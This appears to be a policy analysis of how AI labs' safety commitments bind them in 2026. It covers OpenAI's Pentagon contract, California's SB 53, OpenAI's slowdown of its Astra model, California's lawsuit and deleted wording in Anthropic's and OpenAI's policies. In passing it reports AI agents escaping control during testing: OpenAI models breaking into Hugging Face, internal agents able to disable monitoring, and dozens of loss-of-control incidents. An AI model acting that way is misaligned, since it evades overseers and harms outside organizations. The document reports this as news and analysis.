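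The sentence's reference to the "use" of purchased data weakens the argument about surveillance. If using such data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, the word "use" would have no effect, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a contract pointless. The argument about single searches is harder to answer, because the published terms don't define "tracking" or "monitoring".

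The lawyer Carson imagines also likes the words "the Department understands", which sound weaker than a plain prohibition. But they may help OpenAI, because the Pentagon would find it awkward to tell a court that it had understood something different from what it put in writing.

A sentence this specific probably wasn't left over from a template. It is strong evidence that somebody wanted the contract to cover purchased data, or wanted the public to see that it did. It doesn't show that OpenAI cared about purchased data from the start, because it came three days after the deal, during the protests. The motive doesn't make the clause less binding, just as it didn't for the voting rules that finance ministers put into bonds for the sake of appearances.

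OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That would be a significant limit, but OpenAI published no contract wording for it, and Carson told The Intercept that he didn't believe it was in the contract. When someone pressed Mulligan for the text, she replied, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

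### What the September records added

The full contract was still unpublished in September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of Pentagon records about the department's AI deals. The Intercept had obtained the records through a lawsuit, and officials had blacked out much of the text. Neither of the two articles on the records reports finding the March amendment among them.

One document describes special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom refuse a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a dispute over whether this document was the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after reporters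 had contacted OpenAI, and eventually said it was not the final version. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the clause on refusal rates. But a separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a contract version with the same number as the disputed one.

The Pentagon's denial is also narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI says it "has never agreed" to such language, while the Pentagon's spokesman said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract, which would be true even if an earlier version, since replaced, had contained it. One adjective from a press office is weak evidence, but the signed document gives a better reason to keep the question open.

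Even as a draft, the clause is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, and it fits Hegseth's instruction to use models without extra restrictions. If OpenAI's account is correct, its negotiators were reading drafts and striking out terms they disliked. They are therefore somewhat less likely to have accepted the list of laws without noticing how little it restricted, although they had only three days for that deal.

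The February 27 document has a section called "System Oversight", which officials fully redacted. It could contain OpenAI's right to run its own safety stack, or it could only describe how the Pentagon supervises itself. The Intercept found no such section in the records on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, which may have one too.

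## A safety framework that became enforceable: OpenAI, 2026

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon binds the company because another party signed it, but OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework alone. It first published this safety framework in December 2023, and no law specifically required the company to follow it until SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Within weeks, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. In November, California sued the company over its safety practices, though under older laws.

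### What SB 53 makes binding

The law applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. That section requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they approach ten topics, including setting danger thresholds, using outside testers and managing the risks of models used internally.

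The section sets no thresholds of its own, so a company can comply fully with a lax framework or break a strict one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project, graded the industry's policies in 2025. He told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

| Duty of a large developer | Does the section excuse good faith? |
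|---|---|
| Publish a framework | No |
| Comply with it | No |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model | No |
| Publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to the framework | No |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |

Catastrophic risk here means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

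The good-faith exception is narrow. Suppose a company reasonably misreads one of its own rules and announces that it has complied, but a court later finds that it hasn't. The exception protects the announcement but not the failure to comply. Before SB 53, a badly drafted commitment in a safety framework was mostly an embarrassment. Now the company can be fined for breaking it, even unintentionally.

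### The February dispute over safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman called it the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

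The dispute was about one line in the framework's table of thresholds. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment "before large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for example by deceiving them or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it needed these safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. According to OpenAI, its tests and its own experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

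The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better. The line on cyber risk sets one condition about cyber capability and another about large-scale internal use, but none about autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, the drafters listed long-range autonomy as a subject for further research, so its absence from this line looks like a choice.

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose better. Safeguards against misalignment are there to stop a model from doing harm on its own, and a model that can't stay on task for more than an hour can't do much. The framework's definition of High also gives this reading some support. A model qualifies if it can automate either whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the work of finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A model that can run a whole operation already has a good deal of autonomy, so OpenAI's extra condition would rarely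 matter for it. But the condition makes sense for the second kind of model, which could qualify by finding and exploiting flaws and still need a person to do everything else.

OpenAI's reading replaces a condition that outsiders can check with one they can't. OpenAI had announced that the model was High, so anyone could see that the line applied. Long-range autonomy had no fixed threshold in the framework, and OpenAI used indirect tests and staff judgement to decide that the model lacked it.

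OpenAI's statement of what it meant is direct evidence of intent, but it came after the accusation, when the company had a strong reason to prefer that meaning. Drafting notes or an internal assessment from before February that applied the autonomy test would be much more convincing. Calling the wording "ambiguous", however, was a concession, because a company confident in its text would have said it was clear.

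Read on its own, the line doesn't look ambiguous. OpenAI may well have meant something narrower than it wrote, so a reader who took the line as proof of what OpenAI's staff believed about misalignment could have been wrong. But SB 53 has no good-faith exception to the duty to comply. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would still have violated the law, though its sincere belief in a narrower meaning could reduce the penalty.

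### Two frameworks, one of them for the law

Three months later OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In its May 28 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the document explained how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The introduction to the *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies it as the company's framework under SB 53. The document also serves as OpenAI's public summary for the EU Code.

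Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, so at least two of the leading companies now keep the text they write to comply with the law separate from their voluntary text. A reader has to know which one a sentence comes from.

OpenAI's statutory text contains much more boilerplate. It covers the same four categories as METR's example framework (cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) because the EU Code lists them. Its definition of loss of control includes SB 53's wording about murder, assault, extortion and theft, almost unchanged. Updates go through OpenAI's legal department, which also decides which ones are needed. All this makes the document poor evidence of how OpenAI's researchers think about danger, though it doesn't make it insincere.

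Most of the demanding promises are in the voluntary text. The new document describes "appropriate safety mitigations" that reduce risks to "acceptable levels", and it has no counterpart to the disputed line on misalignment. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but doesn't promise to halt development. The document says that a model with acceptable risks "may be approved for continued development and internal use". One could infer that OpenAI would not approve further development of a model with unacceptable risks, but the sentence doesn't commit OpenAI to that.

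OpenAI's use of a separate document is weak evidence that it wanted to move its legal exposure into a softer text, although the timing, after the February accusation, fits that motive. A company with no such aim would also have had reasons to write one, since the two laws use their own definitions and cover topics that the Preparedness Framework leaves out, such as manipulation. "Acceptable" risk is also a standard term in the EU Code. Whatever the motive, the split may have a large effect on what OpenAI can be fined for.

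That effect is not certain either. OpenAI wrote in the new document that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. A state lawyer could argue that these references bring parts of the older text into the statutory one. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers what a company says about managing such risks anywhere, including in a voluntary policy or a blog post. But a broken promise is harder to prosecute as a false statement than a false report about the present, and the good-faith exception does apply here.

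### The promise to halt development

The Preparedness Framework has a level above High called Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

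During testing in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Critics cited the promise to halt, but OpenAI had not rated any model above High, so by its own ratings the promise didn't yet apply.

That changed with Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model that had not taken part in the breach. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the resulting slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

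OpenAI gave more detail in two 2026 publications, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18 and *Path to Astra* on September 1. The table combines the three announcements. Reinforcement learning is a training stage in which a model learns from rewards.

| What OpenAI did | When | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the breach | The breach |
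| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | After the breach | The breach and Astra (August post); the breach (September post) |
| Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | August 7 | It could not rule out Critical |
| Began monitoring all use of Astra with tools | August 7 | It could not rule out Critical |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | It wanted more evidence of alignment and safer training environments |

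If "halt further development" means stopping work on Astra, OpenAI only partly kept its promise. Some training and testing of the model already met the new controls and went ahead, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale work after the two-week pause.

OpenAI can answer that the promise had not taken effect because it never had a Critical model without sufficient safeguards. On August 7 it had only failed to rule out Critical. On September 1 it formally designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the largest training run four days earlier.

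This answer fits badly with a statement in OpenAI's statutory framework from May. As an example of its caution, OpenAI wrote that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Under that practice, Astra counted as Critical from August 7. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra from then on, so it seems to have treated the model as Critical for security but not for the promise to halt.

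The wording of the promise offers a better defense. The promise lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which it can do before putting them in place. On August 7, OpenAI published a list of stricter controls along with its conclusion about Astra. If that list counts as specifying the safeguards, OpenAI could have satisfied the promise within a day. The wording allows this, though few people who had read "halt further development" would have expected so little.

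By September OpenAI was also describing the requirement differently. In *Path to Astra*, it wrote that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". That is a fair description of what OpenAI did in August, but it is a weaker requirement than a halt.

### What else could explain the pause

The framework may not have caused OpenAI's conduct, even where the two matched. The two-week pause is the action least likely to have come from the framework. It covered the latest models intended for release, not just Astra, and in September OpenAI linked it to the breach. OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21. If the pause began right away, it was over or nearly over by the time OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on August 6.

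OpenAI was also under political pressure that would have given even a company with no framework good reasons to slow down. On August 3, fifteen states demanded answers about the breach, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had leverage over the company because, as KQED noted, its conversion to a for-profit business was tied to an agreement with him. In June, the federal government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a security concern.

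Publicity may also have been a motive, since announcing that a model may be too capable to release safely advertises its capabilities. That motive explains the announcement better than it explains the pause. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. A company looking only for attention would probably have chosen something that took less time and computing power.

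To use invented figures, suppose a company that takes its framework seriously would slow down in this situation 90% of the time, and one merely responding to a breach and to angry officials would do so 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, so the slowdown should raise an undecided reader's confidence that the company takes its framework seriously from 50% to about 56%.

The two steps of August 7 deserve more weight than the rest. OpenAI took them within a day of reaching its conclusion about Astra, and they applied specifically to Astra, which wasn't involved in the breach. We would expect this if staff were using the framework's thresholds to make decisions. Axios reported that OpenAI also described the changes as more than a reaction to the breach. So there is decent evidence that the Critical threshold affected what OpenAI did, but much less evidence that the words "halt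 further development" did.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year. This time the dispute was over the statutory framework, in which OpenAI describes tiers of risk from 1 to 3. According to Forlini, OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Instead, it had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

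OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

The accusation about tiers is weaker than it appears. Forlini writes that OpenAI committed to assigning every new model a tier in each of the four categories, but OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, and it calls most of those for loss of control "exploratory". The missing label for cyber offense hardly matters, because Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. Anyone who knew that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical could work out the tier.

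Loss of control is a more serious problem for OpenAI. In its framework, OpenAI states, "Currently, we estimate the severity and probability of harm" for three kinds of risk, including loss of control. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it carries out under its framework, along with their results, no later than the model's release. If OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra for loss of control under its framework, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't assess them, its statement was wrong for those models. The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" applies to the use of tiers, so it doesn't resolve this.

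OpenAI has possible answers. SB 53 lets a company put its summaries in a longer document, such as the system card that accompanies a new model, and doesn't require a heading called "loss of control". OpenAI tested whether Astra would stay within its authorized scope and promised to report more of its alignment results in the system card. It also assesses models for the ability to improve AI systems, which its statutory framework treats as part of the same risk. A court would have to decide whether results like these count as the required summary. The Midas Project's allegation is still unproven, but it concerns a specific summary that should exist and that outsiders can look for. The February accusation depended much more on how someone reads a sentence.

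### California's suit

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. On September 30, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

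The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also lists a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights a community shares. It does not list SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public mainly by claiming that it had robust monitoring of its models and that it tested them in sandboxes, secure environments strong enough to keep the models from causing damage outside. According to the complaint, OpenAI also assured the public that its experimental tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, failed to follow its own internal policies and went ahead despite evidence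 that its safeguards were inadequate.

"Robust" monitoring is close to the general praise that judges dismissed when Cigna's shareholders sued, but the Unfair Competition Law has a different test. The state only has to show that a statement was likely to mislead the public, not that anyone relied on it when buying shares or that OpenAI meant to deceive. A claim based on a vague assurance could still fail if the assurance is too general for anyone to draw a definite conclusion from it.

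OpenAI's August 18 post may help the state make the assurance more definite. In it, the company said that before the breach its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training runs and tests in which models used tools. The exact wording of OpenAI's earlier assurances therefore matters a great deal. If the company had told the public only that it monitored its models, the statement was true but incomplete. If it had promised constant oversight of such tests, it came close to admitting in the August post that the promise was false.

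OpenAI had published a more specific statement about sandboxes in its statutory framework: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress means outgoing network connections. An engineer could check this statement against the company's systems as they were in July, which nobody could do with the word "robust". However, OpenAI could point out that the statement appears in a list of protections against insiders who might steal a model, and that "restricted" and "by default" both allow exceptions.

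The state also relies on a difference between what OpenAI told investigators and what it told the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its AI agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI disclosed roughly a third of the incidents to the public. That would be deceptive if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list, but less clearly so if it had presented them as examples.

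Other parts of the complaint draw on OpenAI's own publications. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cites the company's disclosure that some of its internal agents could disable monitoring, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both are specific and hurt OpenAI's case, which gives other companies a reason to publish less.

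OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller statement in which the company lists what it did after the breach, including publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one and notifying affected organizations. OpenAI also says it engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state denies this in its complaint and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The statement mostly describes conduct after July, while the allegation of deception concerns what OpenAI told the public before then.

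Bonta did not rely openly on SB 53, although it was written for companies like OpenAI. The older laws have two advantages. They allow a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, and the state is asking for both. They also don't require a link to catastrophic risk. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which is far from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The size of the penalties doesn't explain the choice. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, though a court could count the violations in other ways and reach a much higher figure.

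SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and so lets the state sue over violations of other statutes. But it would be premature to cite the suit as a test of whether a published safety framework is enforceable, because its opening allegations concern public assurances and internal policies, and the state could have made them even if SB 53 had never passed.

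The case is at an early stage. On November 23, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported only that Bonta had defended the suit in his newsletter and accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety". No court had yet ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI also plans to change the Preparedness Framework. It announced on August 18 that it would "evolve" the text to cover safeguards throughout training, but in September it was still applying the existing version to Astra. The promise to "halt further development" is an obvious candidate for change, since OpenAI has now had a Critical model and chose to slow down instead. If OpenAI softens or removes the promise, SB 53 may not require it to explain why, because the duty to justify changes applies to the statutory framework, and OpenAI has designated a different document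 as its statutory framework.

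## Case reports: wording that labs removed

If OpenAI drops its promise to "halt further development", many people will take the deletion as a sign of the company's plans. Observers have drawn similar conclusions from at least four earlier deletions, one by Anthropic, one by Google and two by OpenAI. A deletion seems like better evidence than the absence of a sentence that was never there, because someone had to remove the words. But that person may have been rewriting the whole page, and the company may have changed its conduct long before, or not at all.

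### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised that if its models were about to need stronger safeguards than it had, it would stop training or hold back a release until those safeguards were in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

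| Version | On pausing | On exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "substantial loosening" in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor goes ahead without equivalent ones |
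| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic will delay models in two scenarios, both of which depend on competitors | It "cannot commit to following" its stricter recommendations "unilaterally" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two scenarios, and Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others | Same as 3.0 |

Anthropic drew attention to its commitment to pause, calling it "perhaps the most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's call for such policies. The statement also described the company's protocols as ones "that we are unilaterally adopting". Anthropic's 2023 announcement was a little softer and said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind.

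### What the earlier versions allowed

From the start, Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic expected most amendments to be "incremental". The only reason it gave for loosening the policy substantially was an emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

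In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic said it would ignore other companies' models when judging how much danger its own model added. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

A year later, Anthropic wrote nearly the opposite in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). If a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

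This was probably the most important change before 2026 for anyone relying on the promise, and it was easy to miss. The change log for the 2024 version omits it from the "most notable changes" and describes Anthropic as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the deletion, still called the policy a public commitment of that kind.

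Anthropic had also shown that it would amend requirements as they came due. According to its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026), it finished one round of safety tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it excluded more kinds of insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and none shows bad faith. But someone who had followed the log would have expected Anthropic to consider rewriting a burdensome requirement before complying with it.

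### Why Anthropic removed the promise

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
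- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so a warning from one company was unlikely to lead to joint action.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a fourth argument, that if the company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

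Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was blunter in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next set of thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a pause, or something close to one, that might last years, and he did not think such a pause would be a good idea.

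On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed one threshold, the ability to automate the work of a junior researcher. Crossing it would have required a written case that the model was not pursuing dangerous goals of its own, and Anthropic was already publishing something similar. Only the later thresholds could have forced a pause. So Anthropic removed the promise while it was still easy to keep, but when it could see that keeping it would get harder.

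The rewrite that became Version 3.0 seems to have been under way well before the week of its release, since Karnofsky mentions collecting private comments on earlier drafts and wishing the change had come much sooner. A reader might otherwise suspect a connection to that week's events, because Version 3.0 came out when Anthropic was under heavy government pressure, three days before OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement.

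### Were readers entitled to rely on it?

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and holds the company responsible for that impression.

The critics replied that the impression came from Anthropic. One reported that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the details of its safeguards as it learned more, but they did not think calling the policy a "living document" warned them that the company might remove the central promise. Karnofsky answered that few people had given specifics about who promised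 what to whom.

Williams and Freund take a position between the two in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. They point out that the competitor footnote had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, but they also find that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Their initially negative view of the new version improved as they studied it, partly because Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard and partly because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

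They also point out that Anthropic would now end up with weaker safeguards if it did nothing, a change that is easy to overlook if one asks only whether the old promise was conditional. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead.

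Who is right depends on when someone read the policy. In 2023, readers could reasonably take the promise as unconditional except in a global emergency. That version mentioned only a reckless actor close to causing a catastrophe, so Karnofsky is too generous to it when he claims that the warning about competitors was always there. From October 2024, a footnote made the promise conditional, and a careful reader could have known this. Yet in version 3.0 Anthropic itself described the old policy as committing it to safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", so it can hardly blame outsiders for overlooking the footnote.

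The promise to pause was still a promise until the board removed it, even though the board had the power to amend it. As Judge Randolph pointed out about EPA's guidance, every law is open to change too. But people who planned careers around the promise needed it to last, and no outsider could stop the board from changing it.

### Revisions since February, and a pause

Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* asked whether the company was still willing to pause. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still do so whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 (2026) adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. This commits Anthropic to very little, but it shows that someone wanted to correct the impression that Anthropic had ruled out pauses.

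The revisions also affected the promises that remain. Anthropic still commits to delaying a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and Anthropic doesn't. But it revised the threshold for "highly capable" in April and again in July. The July version makes clear that one test requires overall AI progress to speed up. That test would not be met if AI tools did a great deal of the research but other factors slowed progress enough to offset the gain. Anthropic's stated reason, that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, is plausible. Still, a reader who searched only for changes to the word "delay" would have missed these revisions.

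Anthropic paused on November 30, 2026, nine months after removing the promise. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, a reason very close to the one in the 2023 policy. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which has a section on Anthropic's voluntary actions. The company's policy page, updated on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), still listed the July version as current, so the company had paused without restoring the promise.

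Anthropic did hold back a model for safety reasons after the February deletion, so anyone who had inferred that it no longer would was wrong. But the pause covers only general release, while the 2023 promise also covered training, and Anthropic chose when to begin the pause and can choose when to end it. It may also have had other motives. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share price jumped on the news and that Anthropic had been facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies. The deletion was good evidence that Anthropic no longer wanted to be bound in advance, but much weaker evidence about what it would choose to do.

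### "Safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

US nonprofits briefly describe their mission in a yearly tax return, Form 990. In OpenAI's return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, the description no longer contained the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, pointed this out in February 2026 and took it as a signal that OpenAI now ranked profits above the safety of its products.

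The programmer Simon Willison compared the filings year by year, and they show a more complicated history than some press accounts, which give the impression that "safely" had been in the description from the beginning. Press accounts also differ in which parts of the earlier description they quote.

| Return for | Main wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | OpenAI wants to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly |
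| 2018–2019 | Drops the passage about sharing plans |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaces "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI itself will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with a mission "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

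"Safely" appeared in only two years of OpenAI's tax returns. "Safe" had been there since 2016, and OpenAI removed it at the same time, so the deletion was larger than the headlines suggested. If removing "safely" showed that OpenAI cared less about safety, adding it for 2022 should have shown that the company had started to care more, but hardly anyone drew that conclusion.

A more ordinary explanation is that someone replaced an old paragraph with OpenAI's standard statement of purpose and wasn't thinking about safety at all. The company had used the new sentence for years, and its April 2018 charter contains it word for word, apart from a definition of artificial general intelligence in the middle.

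The sentence came from the charter, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI adopted it in this return, after filing six returns with different wording while the charter was already in force. "Restores" is also the wrong word, because no earlier return had contained the sentence. The return also omits the charter's next sentence, in which OpenAI says it will try to build "safe and beneficial" AI.

The company's restructuring probably explains the timing better. In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its business into a for-profit corporation with ordinary shareholders, controlled by the nonprofit, and gave the corporation and the nonprofit the same one-sentence mission. It would have been natural to use that sentence in the tax return a few weeks later. The restructuring also made another deleted phrase, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", very awkward to keep. The removal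 of that phrase got less attention than the removal of "safely", but it matches the change in OpenAI's structure.

OpenAI's treatment of safety did not track whether the word "safely" appeared in its tax returns. In May 2024, when the word was still there, OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. In February 2026, after removing the word, it disbanded a much smaller team that worked on mission alignment. Six months later it slowed work on Astra over cyber risks, at considerable cost.

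The deletion didn't remove OpenAI's safety obligations either. Under the agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed the restructuring, a safety committee can stop a release, and directors deciding safety questions must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The mission's wording therefore has some legal importance. A director could still argue that unsafe AI doesn't benefit humanity, but could no longer cite the word "safely" in support.

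The deletion is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's view of safety. A company that had stopped caring about safety might have made it, but so might one whose lawyers were using the same sentence in all its documents, and the second kind is common.

### Two bans on military work

OpenAI's usage policy once banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On January 10, 2024, the company replaced the policy with a shorter one. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others and kept a ban on developing or using weapons, but omitted "military and warfare." The Intercept reported the change two days later, and critics inferred that OpenAI was preparing to work with armed forces.

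A spokesperson first explained that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. This was true of the rewrite as a whole, but it didn't explain why OpenAI kept one ban as an example and dropped the other. The company then said more specifically that some national security work fitted its mission, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was already developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anna Makanju, then its vice president of global affairs, said that month that people had read the old wording as banning all military work, including uses that OpenAI considered worthwhile.

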